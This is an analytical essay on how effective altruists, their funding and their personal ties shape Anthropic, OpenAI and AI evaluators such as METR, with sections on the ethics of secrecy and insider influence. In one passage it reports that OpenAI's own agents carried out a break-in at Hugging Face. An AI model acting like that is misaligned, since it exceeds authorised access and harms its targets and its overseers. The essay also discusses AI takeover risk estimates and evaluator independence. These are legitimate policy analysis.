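The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, once looked like a more promising route. In 2025 its members included Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity has long had GiveWell's support. But the directors it had chosen by October 2026 all came from big business. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

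Some of Anthropic's founders were close to effective altruism long before they were rich. The founders control the company because they started it. A critic can fairly say that people shaped by the movement run Anthropic, but claiming that the movement's organisations run it would require evidence that the founders take instructions from those organisations, and no one has produced any.

### The argument about Anthropic's candour

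In 2025 Wired asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about effective altruism. She said she wasn't the expert on it, didn't identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

People on the movement's forum found this hard to believe and began listing the connections. Dario Amodei had written a guest post for GiveWell's blog and was the 43rd person to sign a pledge, popular among effective altruists, to give away at least a tenth of their income. Askell was the 67th. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, and on their 2017 wedding page the couple said they were "both excited about effective altruism". Open Philanthropy had also disclosed several of these personal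 ties in connection with its 2017 grant to OpenAI.

Most of the critics objected to the suggestion that there was little connection to effective altruism, not to whether she used the label for herself. One wrote that if Anthropic was evasive about facts anyone could look up, it was harder to trust the company to be honest when more was at stake.

An Anthropic employee who does identify as an effective altruist replied that the two quotations were misleading in isolation and that he wouldn't have said them himself, but that almost anyone would look bad if a journalist picked out their worst sentences. He said the company feels far more like part of the movement than nearly any other large firm does, but far less than the movement's own organisations do. He also pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists. Others thought it was unfair to quote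 somebody's wedding page.

I think the critics were mostly right. Daniela Amodei was free to disown the label, and she may have meant it, but "not the expert" is an odd description of someone with her history. It would have misled Wired readers who wanted to know what Anthropic's leaders believed. It was still a small offence compared with a secret agreement, because the evidence was public and her critics found it quickly. Anthropic had an obvious reason to keep its distance after FTX collapsed, but doing it this way gave people who already suspected a hidden network another reason for suspicion.

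### Can Anthropic's success soften its watchdogs?

The suspicion about the watchdogs depends on a series of steps: that Anthropic's success makes its staff and investors rich, that they give money away, that some of it reaches the groups that watch AI companies, that those groups come to depend on it, and that they then treat Anthropic leniently. The evidence gets weaker with each step.

The filing and the share price show that people have become rich, and the Public Benefit Fund and employees' pledges show that a good deal of that wealth is going to charity. It is less certain whether it will reach watchdogs. Coefficient Giving already funds AI safety work, and the people behind it invested in Anthropic, so there is some connection. The donors of the newer and much larger sums haven't chosen the recipients.

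The evidence that METR depends financially on Anthropic is mixed. Bass writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which is literally false because METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. In 2024 it raised about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors. Bass mainly argues that the foundations funding METR would suffer if Anthropic failed. This could be true of some of them without applying to METR's whole budget.

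Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned from FTX's collapse not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But having five funders protects a charity much less if all five hold Anthropic shares.

The public record mostly contradicts the charge that people in the safety movement go easy on Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who fears advanced AI and admires parts of Anthropic, judged the company's leaked bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report, and in November 2026 said the report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Nolan reported that Anthropic was by then losing allies in the safety movement.

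Still, unpublished criticism leaves no record, and evidence from other industries gives some reason to worry. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than the rest. The researchers needn't have been dishonest, since sponsors can influence which questions they study.

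Money could also weaken the watchdogs as a group without changing any watchdog's mind. Suppose there are ten, each with a budget of $1 million. Five want better testing and five want Anthropic to stop. If donors who work at Anthropic double the budgets of the first five every year and the other budgets stay the same, then after three years the first five have 89% of the money. Every group still says what it said before, and no donor has pressured anyone. I find this more plausible than bribery, and it would be much harder to spot.

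Friendship may matter as much as money. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No". The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The essay adds that METR has too few staff for the job and no powers that Anthropic couldn't take away, though neither problem depends on personal ties.

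The evaluators also have close ties to each other. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published an open letter saying that AI companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) looked into who they were. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Both organisations are among the four that OpenAI has invited to assess it on site. Some overlap is normal in a young field with few experts, but it means the opinions of four evaluators may be worth less than four independent ones.

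### The political charge

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. He has also called the funding behind AI safety advocacy "propaganda money".

By September 2026 much of the administration had joined in criticizing effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) gives examples. An official Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military, and his under secretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous". Sankar, a senior executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military,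 went furthest. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) describes effective altruism as "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compares its adherents to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard.

Without the insults, the charge is serious. Rich believers in a philosophy most voters have never heard of pay for researchers who warn about AI, journalists who report the warnings and nonprofits that propose remedies. One remedy would require companies to admit outside evaluators, whom the believers also fund. People move between these jobs. Much of the money comes from shares in one company, Anthropic, which could comply with strict rules more easily than a startup could. Bass describes the result as a "self-amplifying feedback loop", in which a more valuable Anthropic means more money for warnings and so more demand for regulation. This can happen without anyone lying,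 but people outside the loop never voted for it.

Parts of this charge are well documented, particularly the shared funders and the movement of staff, but the claim about regulatory capture is weaker. California's law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it mostly spares the startups that Sacks wanted to protect. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 fits that claim better, because it would have overridden some state laws, but effective altruists were among its critics.

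The charges also conflict. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) complains that METR works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Bass complains that METR depends on Anthropic. Public money is the obvious alternative to money from Anthropic's shareholders, so a critic who rejects both ought to say who should fund METR's work instead.

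According to Forlini, the administration wants to avoid regulation because it fears losing ground to China and hurting the stock market. Attacking effective altruism helps, since mocking a strange philosophy is easier than arguing with the 63% of Americans who told Politico's pollsters that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The officials' motives don't make the charge false, though. It still needs to be checked against evidence, which a student newspaper tried to supply.

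### What the Stanford Review found

In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper that Peter Thiel co-founded, published an investigation by Justin Wang (2026), *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. It alleges a "premeditated effort" to use the break-in at Hugging Face, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

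The investigation begins with the timing of two bills and a letter. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a version of another AI bill. The letter came out five days after the bills. Anthropic ranks second among the sources of Lieu's campaign money and first among Obernolte's. Such rankings usually combine gifts from a company's employees and its political committee, because American companies can't give to federal candidates directly.

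Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and Wang traced their personal and financial ties. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund. His colleague Steven Adler donated to a political committee that gets most of its funds from Public First, a nonprofit that Anthropic largely finances. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving, has supported Encode.

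These connections are real, and they answer a fair question about who backed a letter signed by over a thousand employees. But the letter's website named both nonprofits as supporters, and Encode publishes a list of its funders, so the organisers were reasonably open about their aims and affiliations. Some of the links are also very weak. The investigation counts Adler's work at the Roots of Progress Institute against him, but the institute exists to promote technological progress, so working there is poor evidence of involvement in a campaign against it.

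The investigation's evidence does not support the word "premeditated". Campaigners for any cause will use an alarming event to press for a law they already want. OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in, and nobody has shown that effective altruists caused it or decided when OpenAI would disclose it. The investigation also describes the letter as a call to slow down, but the letter was a request for the means to slow down later.

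Coxon's resignation raises a similar problem. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had feared advanced AI for years before he joined OpenAI and Anthropic, and that his network helped him make the most of his exit. Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, concedes that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Coxon also left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, a financial sacrifice that makes publicity a less likely motive. He may well have had help with the announcement, as people who resign on principle often do. Joining Anthropic in order to resign from it would be entryism, but his long-held fear doesn't prove that he planned to do this.

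This evidence shows people who know each other, share funders, agree on many things and sometimes plan campaigns together, which is also how trade associations, churches and environmental groups work. None of it shows a person or committee giving orders to the rest.

### What the other side spends

Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, according to Canelakes. Leading the Future, the network that OpenAI's president helped to fund, launched with more than $100 million in backing. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but that total covers global health and farm animals as well as AI. The safety side has had less money than the other side in electoral politics, but it probably has more in research and nonprofit advocacy. It could become much richer once Anthropic's employees can give their shares away.

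Both sides use campaign groups, friendly nonprofits and well-connected advisers. OpenAI has also used the courts. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, which had three full-time staff. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to its top lawyer, Nathan Calvin, as he sat down to dinner with his wife. OpenAI demanded his private messages about California's AI safety bill as well as anything to do with Musk.

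Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind it. This was a legitimate question, much like the one the Stanford Review asked a year later. Encode said that Musk had not funded it. But the request for messages about a state bill went well beyond whether Musk had funded Encode, and answering a subpoena can take up much of a tiny organisation's time. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, said publicly that this didn't seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

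Another recipient was the San Francisco Foundation, which had led a coalition pressing California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In November 2026 Anthropic pledged $50 million to a fund at the foundation for Bay Area nonprofits. The first grants went to a food bank, a shelter and similar causes, and nothing suggests that the gift was a reward for the campaign over OpenAI. But it shows that an AI company's ordinary charity can easily reach an organisation that has criticised its main rival.

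### Too powerful or too tame?

Williams (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Williams thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and he wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine published by the Center for AI Safety, which has received money from Open Philanthropy. At least one organisation with such funding was evidently willing to publish an attack on the movement its funder came from.

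Sacks and Williams could both be right, because a movement can have enough power to shape the rules and still be unwilling to shut the industry down. Compulsory outside evaluation is the kind of policy such a movement would favour. People who want no regulation would call it a power grab and those who want a ban would call it a surrender, because it would give evaluators more work and influence while Anthropic could go on building more powerful models.

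The two charges are harder to combine when it comes to a slowdown. If the movement's fortune depends on Anthropic's share price, a real halt to AI development would destroy much of it. Critics who say that effective altruists are pushing for a halt can't also say that greed motivates the movement, unless they think the halt would spare Anthropic. Williams would be wrong about the movement if it campaigned hard for a halt at its own expense.

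Grant records should eventually help settle this. In early 2026, a writer on the movement's forum suggested checking over five years whether wealth from Anthropic comes to supply more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and whether groups that recommend binding limits on frontier developers grow more slowly than the rest. Most Anthropic employees can't give their shares away until spring 2027, so the first useful figures are probably at least a year off.

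## Arguments for and against a small group steering AI companies

Tracing the money and friendships behind AI safety can show who influences AI companies, but not whether they should. People who defend influencing the companies from within usually appeal to an emergency, while critics appeal to democratic accountability. Both arguments are easier to judge with their steps written out.

### The emergency argument

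1. Decisions inside AI companies could kill a very large number of people.
2. Governments are not acting in time to prevent this.
3. Well-placed insiders can lower the risk.
4. They can do so without breaking a duty to anyone.
5. So they may do it.

The size of the danger is a matter of judgement. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security. Their median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100, but individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. In an earlier forecasting tournament, most estimates of the chance of extinction alone, from experts and skilled forecasters, lay between about one in a million and 37%.

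*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, objects that such polls collect personal opinions about something unprecedented and give them a false precision. It also objects to multiplying a small probability by endless future generations, which makes every present concern look trivial. A defender can leave future generations out, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who thinks the 1% is a guess won't find this decisive, but governments also have to judge new dangers without a record of past cases.

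Governments do seem slow. According to Fattahi (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries backed, warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, of whom only about three push for safety even when it disadvantages them.

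But the essay also estimates that the number of members of Congress who have raised the subject doubles about every five and a half months. If the trend held, every member would have raised it within two years. The safety movement also caused some of the delay, because many of its members long preferred to work quietly. They can't fairly keep politicians uninformed and then cite that ignorance as a reason to act without them. The emergency argument is therefore more convincing from people who also try to hand the decision to governments, as the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did.

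Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has tried to estimate how much insiders could achieve. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in a world like today's, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to add safeguards, and at about 7% with a slowdown and a strong, enforced international agreement. He has since narrowed the gap between these estimates. His figures still imply that a few insiders leave most of the risk in place, so a critic can argue that they should work for the agreement instead. The insiders can reply that somebody has to work on safeguards until there is an agreement, and that the figures don't measure how much worse things would be if all ten left.

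Whether insiders break a duty depends on how they act. A safety researcher who is open about her worries deceives nobody, but an engineer who secretly delays his company's products deceives his employer. His defender might compare him to a lorry driver who disobeys his boss to avoid hitting a child, but the driver can see the child, whereas the engineer relies on a disputed forecast and decides for everyone else that it is good enough. The emergency argument therefore justifies open work inside a company much better than it justifies sabotage.

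### The accountability argument

1. Decisions that endanger everyone should rest with an authority that people can hold to account.
2. A self-selected group of safety advocates is not such an authority.
3. Open ways to influence the decisions exist, such as legislation, journalism and public campaigns.
4. So the group should use those and not try to steer the companies itself.

*EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) is a critical essay by a blogger who has many friends in the effective altruism movement and doesn't think its aims are generally malign. Rao asks who is entitled to decide which problems come first. In his view, effective altruists are good at quantifying their uncertainty but bad at doubting the framework that produces the numbers. He thinks this would be harmless in a school of philosophy, but effective altruism influences where careers and capital go, so he wants checks on its growing power.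 Loi and colleagues add that because almost everyone opposes extinction, a group that works to prevent it can seem neutral and avoid "the harder task of democratic legitimation".

Most people accept exceptions to the demand for accountable authority. A passer-by who sees someone trapped in a fire may break a window without asking the owner. But that act is brief, the damage is visible, and the owner can demand an explanation the next day. Influence over an AI company may last for years without outsiders learning of it. Even if an emergency excuses the people who exert that influence from asking permission first, they still have to explain themselves afterwards.

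The two arguments conflict most directly over whether open routes can work fast enough. Even if they can, that isn't a reason for everyone to stay out of the companies, because one person can test models at Anthropic while another lobbies Congress. The accountability argument rules out replacing public decisions with private ones, but someone can accept it and still take a safety job.

### Executives have no mandate either

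In November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei answered (Fortune, 2025). He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people making decisions about AI and called for regulation.

Removing safety advocates from AI companies would not make the companies more democratic, because the advocates' share of the power would go to executives and investors, not to the public. But the executives' lack of a mandate doesn't give the advocates one. Executives are also easier to hold to account in some ways, because their identities are public, a board can dismiss them, and prosecutors can find them. A director who publishes his views before joining, as Christiano did, is almost as visible as an executive, but a group that hides its purpose is not.

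A small group needs less authority to delay a release briefly than to make a lasting change. A delay usually leaves other people free to decide later, although it has drawbacks too, for instance for patients whom a better model might have helped. If the group chooses the values of a system that everybody ends up relying on, that choice may be permanent.

Advocates might cite opinion polls as evidence of a public mandate. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June and found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. These results make it hard to claim that safety advocates are forcing an unpopular goal on the country. But these voters haven't chosen who should operate the off switch, and the poll didn't include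 people outside the United States, who would share the danger.

### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI's charter makes an unusual promise: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, as a trustee does for a child who will inherit. Taken literally, the promise supports insiders who want more caution. A director who holds back a dangerous model is serving the company's stated purpose. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 were also serving it, if they honestly thought humanity would be better off.

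The promise may not bind anyone, though. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) argues that a duty to everyone is so broad that it is hard to see how it could constrain a company. Since the 2025 restructuring, the mission is supposed to come first in decisions about safety and security. In other decisions, directors balance it against shareholders' interests, and the Delaware courts haven't defined that balance. Members of the public can't sue to enforce it, but the state's attorney general can, and so can shareholders if directors ignore the public benefit.

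Latsonas uses *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case, to show how demanding a real fiduciary duty is. Two men had gone into business together on a lease. As the lease was running out, the landlord offered one of them, Salmon, a more valuable deal, and he took it without telling his partner. The court held that he should have disclosed the offer. By that standard, people who owe a duty to humanity also owe it information, so they can't use the duty to justify bold action on humanity's behalf and then hide what they did.

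OpenAI has also changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and the latest version dropped all references to safety (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026, it published principles that call for democratic processes to make the key decisions about AI, rather than AI labs alone. The Decoder wondered how this would work while AI labs were putting millions into super PACs. If OpenAI means to follow these principles, neither Altman nor the staff who worry about his decisions should have the final say, and both should be helping to build a public process that could make these decisions.

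### Kant's publicity test

The publicity test, which counts against plans that could succeed only in secret, comes from Immanuel Kant's essay "Perpetual Peace" (1795). Kant thought a plan was unjust to the people it affected if they would all resist the rule behind it once they heard it. One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its own. If it announced this plan, the small states would unite against it.

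A plan can pass this test and still be unjust. As Kant recognised, a ruler with overwhelming power can announce any plan, because nobody can stop him. Kant therefore added a second principle, that a plan which *needs* publicity to succeed is in harmony with people's rights. An open letter or a public campaign is such a plan, since it can't work unless people hear about it.

The result of the test depends heavily on the rule's wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police operation against the mafia. "We will raid them on Tuesday" fails because the gangsters would hide, yet the raid isn't unjust. "The police may keep the dates of raids secret" passes easily. Similarly, "we take jobs on product teams in order to delay the products" fails, while "we do whatever best prevents a catastrophe" might pass, though it could describe the same conduct.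 Kant didn't explain how general the rule should be. A sensible safeguard is to include in the rule whatever fact the other side would most want to know.

The encyclopedia also discusses the philosopher David Luban's suggestion that resistance counts against a plan only if the resistance has some moral justification. If managers would stop a secret saboteur purely to protect their profits, their opposition would be little evidence of whether he was wrong. But his colleagues and the company's customers would also object to being deceived, with good reason.

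### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick reached almost the opposite conclusion from Kant. He thought an act might be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly. A lie might do good as long as nearly everybody else keeps telling the truth. If people publicly accepted such lies, their respect for honesty would decay and the harm would outweigh the good. Sidgwick contrasted this with celibacy. Society would die out if everyone were celibate, but it can openly allow celibacy because people will still want to marry even when they know they don't have to.

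Sidgwick reached the odd conclusion that if it is dangerous for people to believe that secrecy can make an act right, that belief should itself stay fairly secret. Bernard Williams condemned this as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because an enlightened few would manage everyone else. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), arguing that anyone who judges acts by their results must accept that it is sometimes right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do or recommend in public.

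A safety advocate who agreed with them might feel free to mislead an AI company, but would struggle to meet Sidgwick's conditions. He thought cases of justified deception were rare, and he warned that concealment damages a person's own habit of truthfulness. He also thought that nobody could justify a lie by assuming that similar people wouldn't tell it, if those people reasoned the same way. Many people in AI safety reason from consequences and share the same fear, so if hidden influence looks right to one of them, it will probably look right to many. Once outsiders discovered a few cases, they would distrust other advocates too, including those who had been honest.

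### Hidden aims and private discussions

A group can reject secret aims and still hold private meetings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical courts whose real purpose is to keep the peace, but which let people believe it is justice so that they will accept the verdicts. It compares these courts with a public authority that refuses to say whether a document exists. The refusal can be acceptable if the public has debated the permitted reasons for it and somebody checks how officials use them. People then know what the authority is for and when it may stay silent, whereas they are wrong about what the courts are for.

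Most confidentiality at AI companies is like the authority's. Directors can argue in private about whether to release a model, because everybody knows the board exists, who sits on it and what it may decide. Researchers can keep quiet about a security flaw until someone has fixed it. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI largely met this standard too, because the foundation published its aims and its personal ties, though nobody published what its director later said in board meetings.

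The directors' secrecy before they voted to dismiss Altman was ordinary confidentiality, but their silence afterwards about their reasons went beyond that.

### The power of donors

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks democracies are too grateful to rich donors. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholar addresses the problems with philanthropy*, he says big philanthropy is an exercise of power and deserves scrutiny. Voters can't remove the head of a foundation, and competitors can't put the foundation out of business. More than 90% of the roughly 100,000 private foundations in the United States had no website. Taxpayers also share the cost of donations, because a $1,000 gift costs a donor taxed at 40% only $600.

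The blogger Scott Alexander parodied Reich in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), complaining in Reich's own style that writing books is an unaccountable, nontransparent and perpetual exercise of power, and that we ought to stop praising authors. The parody has a fair point, because a great many good things are unaccountable in this sense. But people can ignore a book, much as they can ignore the results of research that a donor pays for. A donor whose grant comes with a seat on a company's board has more power, because others can't ignore that donor's vote.

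Reich wants to reform foundations, not abolish them. CSIP Ashoka's *Just Giving* explains that he values them because they can take risks and think decades ahead, while elections push politicians to focus on the present. Open Philanthropy's early work on AI fits this defence well, because few voters were worried about AI in 2016. But the defence works best for experiments that the public can later adopt or reject. It gives much less support to a donor who helps direct a company whose products everyone will have to live with.

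Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, worries about paternalism as well as unequal influence. In *Benevolent giving and the problem of paternalism* (2019), she argues that donors who act as if entitled to pursue their own idea of the good as far as possible can fail to respect people, even if the gift helps. Applied to AI, her view implies that donors who protect people from a catastrophe should also give them some say in how it is done.

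### ControlAI and the "Spectre"

Gabriel Alfour thinks the safety movement has spent ten years avoiding the obvious alternative of telling people plainly what it fears. He devised the Direct Institutional Plan of the campaign group ControlAI, whose staff send lawmakers cold emails, brief them in person on the risk of extinction from superintelligence, and ask for their public support. Experts had warned him that politicians would find the subject too extreme. In a 2026 essay, he reported that in little more than a year the group had briefed over 150 British lawmakers and that 112 had backed its campaign for binding regulation. He also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates on the subject in January 2026.

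Alfour blames the delay on the "Spectre", his name for the movement's tendency to keep finding respectable alternatives to speaking out. He doesn't mean a person or a conspiracy. A worried investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety team, and a policy expert can work at a think tank that hardly mentions extinction. Alfour writes that each choice is defensible, but that together they spare people from alienating friends in the industry and serve insiders' status more than the common good.

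A reader of the essay doubted that the figures showed success. By his count, only 35 of the 112 supporters sat in the House of Commons, about 5% of its members, and the rest were in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. He looked up five of the MPs and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. A motion on the dangers of chatbots had attracted 33 MPs, so perhaps it isn't difficult to get that many to sign something critical of AI. He added that the Lords debate several subjects every working day. Another reader distinguished between signing a vague statement and passing a law that costs companies a lot of money.

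Alfour answered that he was rebutting the claim that politicians wouldn't listen, not reporting on the campaign's impact. The figures do show that claim is wrong, but they don't show that briefing lawmakers reduces risk more than testing models does. The essay is still hard on people who chose testing. The MP who had spoken about superintelligence relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, an evaluator of the kind Alfour considers a distraction.

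*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives more evidence of reticence about AI risks, though its author warns that he has an interest because his think tank does this kind of advocacy. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". Most of those organisations probably don't believe in a takeover, so their silence proves little. A joint submission by about ten groups is stronger evidence. Most of them had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, but their text named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign the submission, but admits that it removed the page about risks from its own website.

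ControlAI's briefings show that it is possible to speak plainly to powerful people. Giving up private meetings would also leave officials with the industry's account. According to a count cited in the essay, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Alfour's complaint is strongest against people who get such meetings but leave out what worries them most.

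### A broader coalition

Even plain speech about extinction attracts few people. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which argues for an alliance with people who worry about jobs, children and data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join forces with such people. He said that Congress will do something about AI in any case, and that whoever organises will shape what it does.

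The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would end up dropping extinction from its demands. He thinks AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. In a 2025 poll, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. McCoy can cite this as proof that safety advocates need allies, while Leicht can reply that those allies would outvote them. Safety advocates and their allies could still campaign together for measures that help both, such as independent testing, while being open that their fears differ.

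Pretending would bring back the problem of hidden aims. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure accused ControlAI of pretending in an earlier campaign against deepfakes, which he guessed was mainly meant to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and defended its case against deepfakes. Whoever was right, an outside campaign can fail Kant's test as easily as an insider can. A group that opposes a data centre because it fears superintelligence ought to say so to the neighbours who are protesting with it over the noise.

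AI safety's leaders now recommend more public work than they used to. In a survey of 17 experts around early 2024, one of the main complaints was that the field was too insular. Daniel Filan, now at METR, remarked that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. In a February 2026 survey, respondents chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy came first and policy and governance second, while technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by only 15%.

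Respondents were asked where to add resources, so those who picked advocacy may still think technical research matters more overall. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and then presented the result as what leaders in the field believe. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety. Still, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. Critics have a similar fear about AI companies and the people trying to steer them.

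## Rules on disclosure, conflicts of interest and speaking out

Voters who distrust Paul Christiano and engineers who admire him need the same facts about him, such as what he wants from OpenAI and what would make him leave. Insiders can volunteer some of this information, but how much more they can tell the public depends on their contracts and the law. Outsiders usually can't check what insiders say unless the company gives them access.

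### Stating aims and naming a reason to resign

An insider who publicly explains why she is joining is hard to accuse of hiding her aims, and the company can't easily present her arrival as an endorsement. Christiano published his reasons when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and asked people to judge developers by behaviour they can verify. Carlsmith did the same before starting at Anthropic, and also settled terms for speaking in public.

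Such a statement can be less frank than it looks. Christiano noted that he had softened his writing, and his readers argued about whether a board seat justified this. One thought it sensible for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and give up their public voice while others stayed independent. Another thought it crazy that anyone had to choose between joining and speaking freely. Readers can at least allow for softened language if the writer admits to it. A statement also goes out of date, so a director ought to renew it every year or so.

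A resignation condition is an event, named in advance, that would make an insider leave. It guards against drift, where each compromise looks small compared with the last. Companies face the same problem with their safety thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wants them to honour a threshold even when they think it shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to discount it. He accepts that a company may relax a rule on good evidence, but he sets a much higher bar when a decision is already pending. An employee could treat her own condition the same way, revising it during a quiet period but not when the company has just met it.

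Karnofsky explained in his 2025 interview why he wouldn't name a level of ability at which he would stop building AI. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of having harmful goals, he wouldn't want to be part of the project. If nobody could tell what its goals were, he would ask what stopping would achieve. Stopping might shock governments into acting, or everyone might laugh and carry on. He called this a political judgement and didn't think he could draw the line beforehand.

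His answer is honest, but it leaves the decision to the moment when the pressure to continue is greatest. Conditions about a company's conduct are easier to set. A researcher could write, for example, that she will resign within a month if the company releases a model over its safety team's written objection and doesn't tell the public about the objection. She would know whether this had happened. If her managers knew about the condition, they could avoid it by making sure the team never wrote anything down, but if nobody knew, nobody could hold her to it. Todd's advice to give the list to friends is a reasonable compromise for most employees. A director, who has more power, should publish at least the main condition.

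### Shares and recusal

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. If a safety researcher owns $5 million in shares and the price falls 10% because her warning delays a launch, she loses $500,000. One reader of Carlsmith's announcement asked why he was comfortable with this. The reader thought someone evaluating how Claude should behave shouldn't stand to lose huge sums by concluding that further training was unsafe.

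An Anthropic employee who owns shares replied that the shares had hardly ever come to mind during internal arguments for things that would cost the company money. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders needn't take the claim on trust, but thought that friendships, status and the fear of hurting people's feelings distorted judgement far more than shares did. That could well be true, but social pressure doesn't remove financial pressure. Someone else concluded that safety staff should refuse the shares and also plan how to resist their friends' opinions.

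Shares can also make a warning more credible, because a researcher who asks for a delay that will cost her money probably means it. One participant thought this worked mainly inside a company, where the researcher can tell her colleagues that the delay will hurt her as much as them. The argument works badly with the public, since many people believe companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. A researcher who argues mostly with colleagues therefore has some reason to keep her shares, while anyone whose job is to reassure the public about a model's safety would do better without them.

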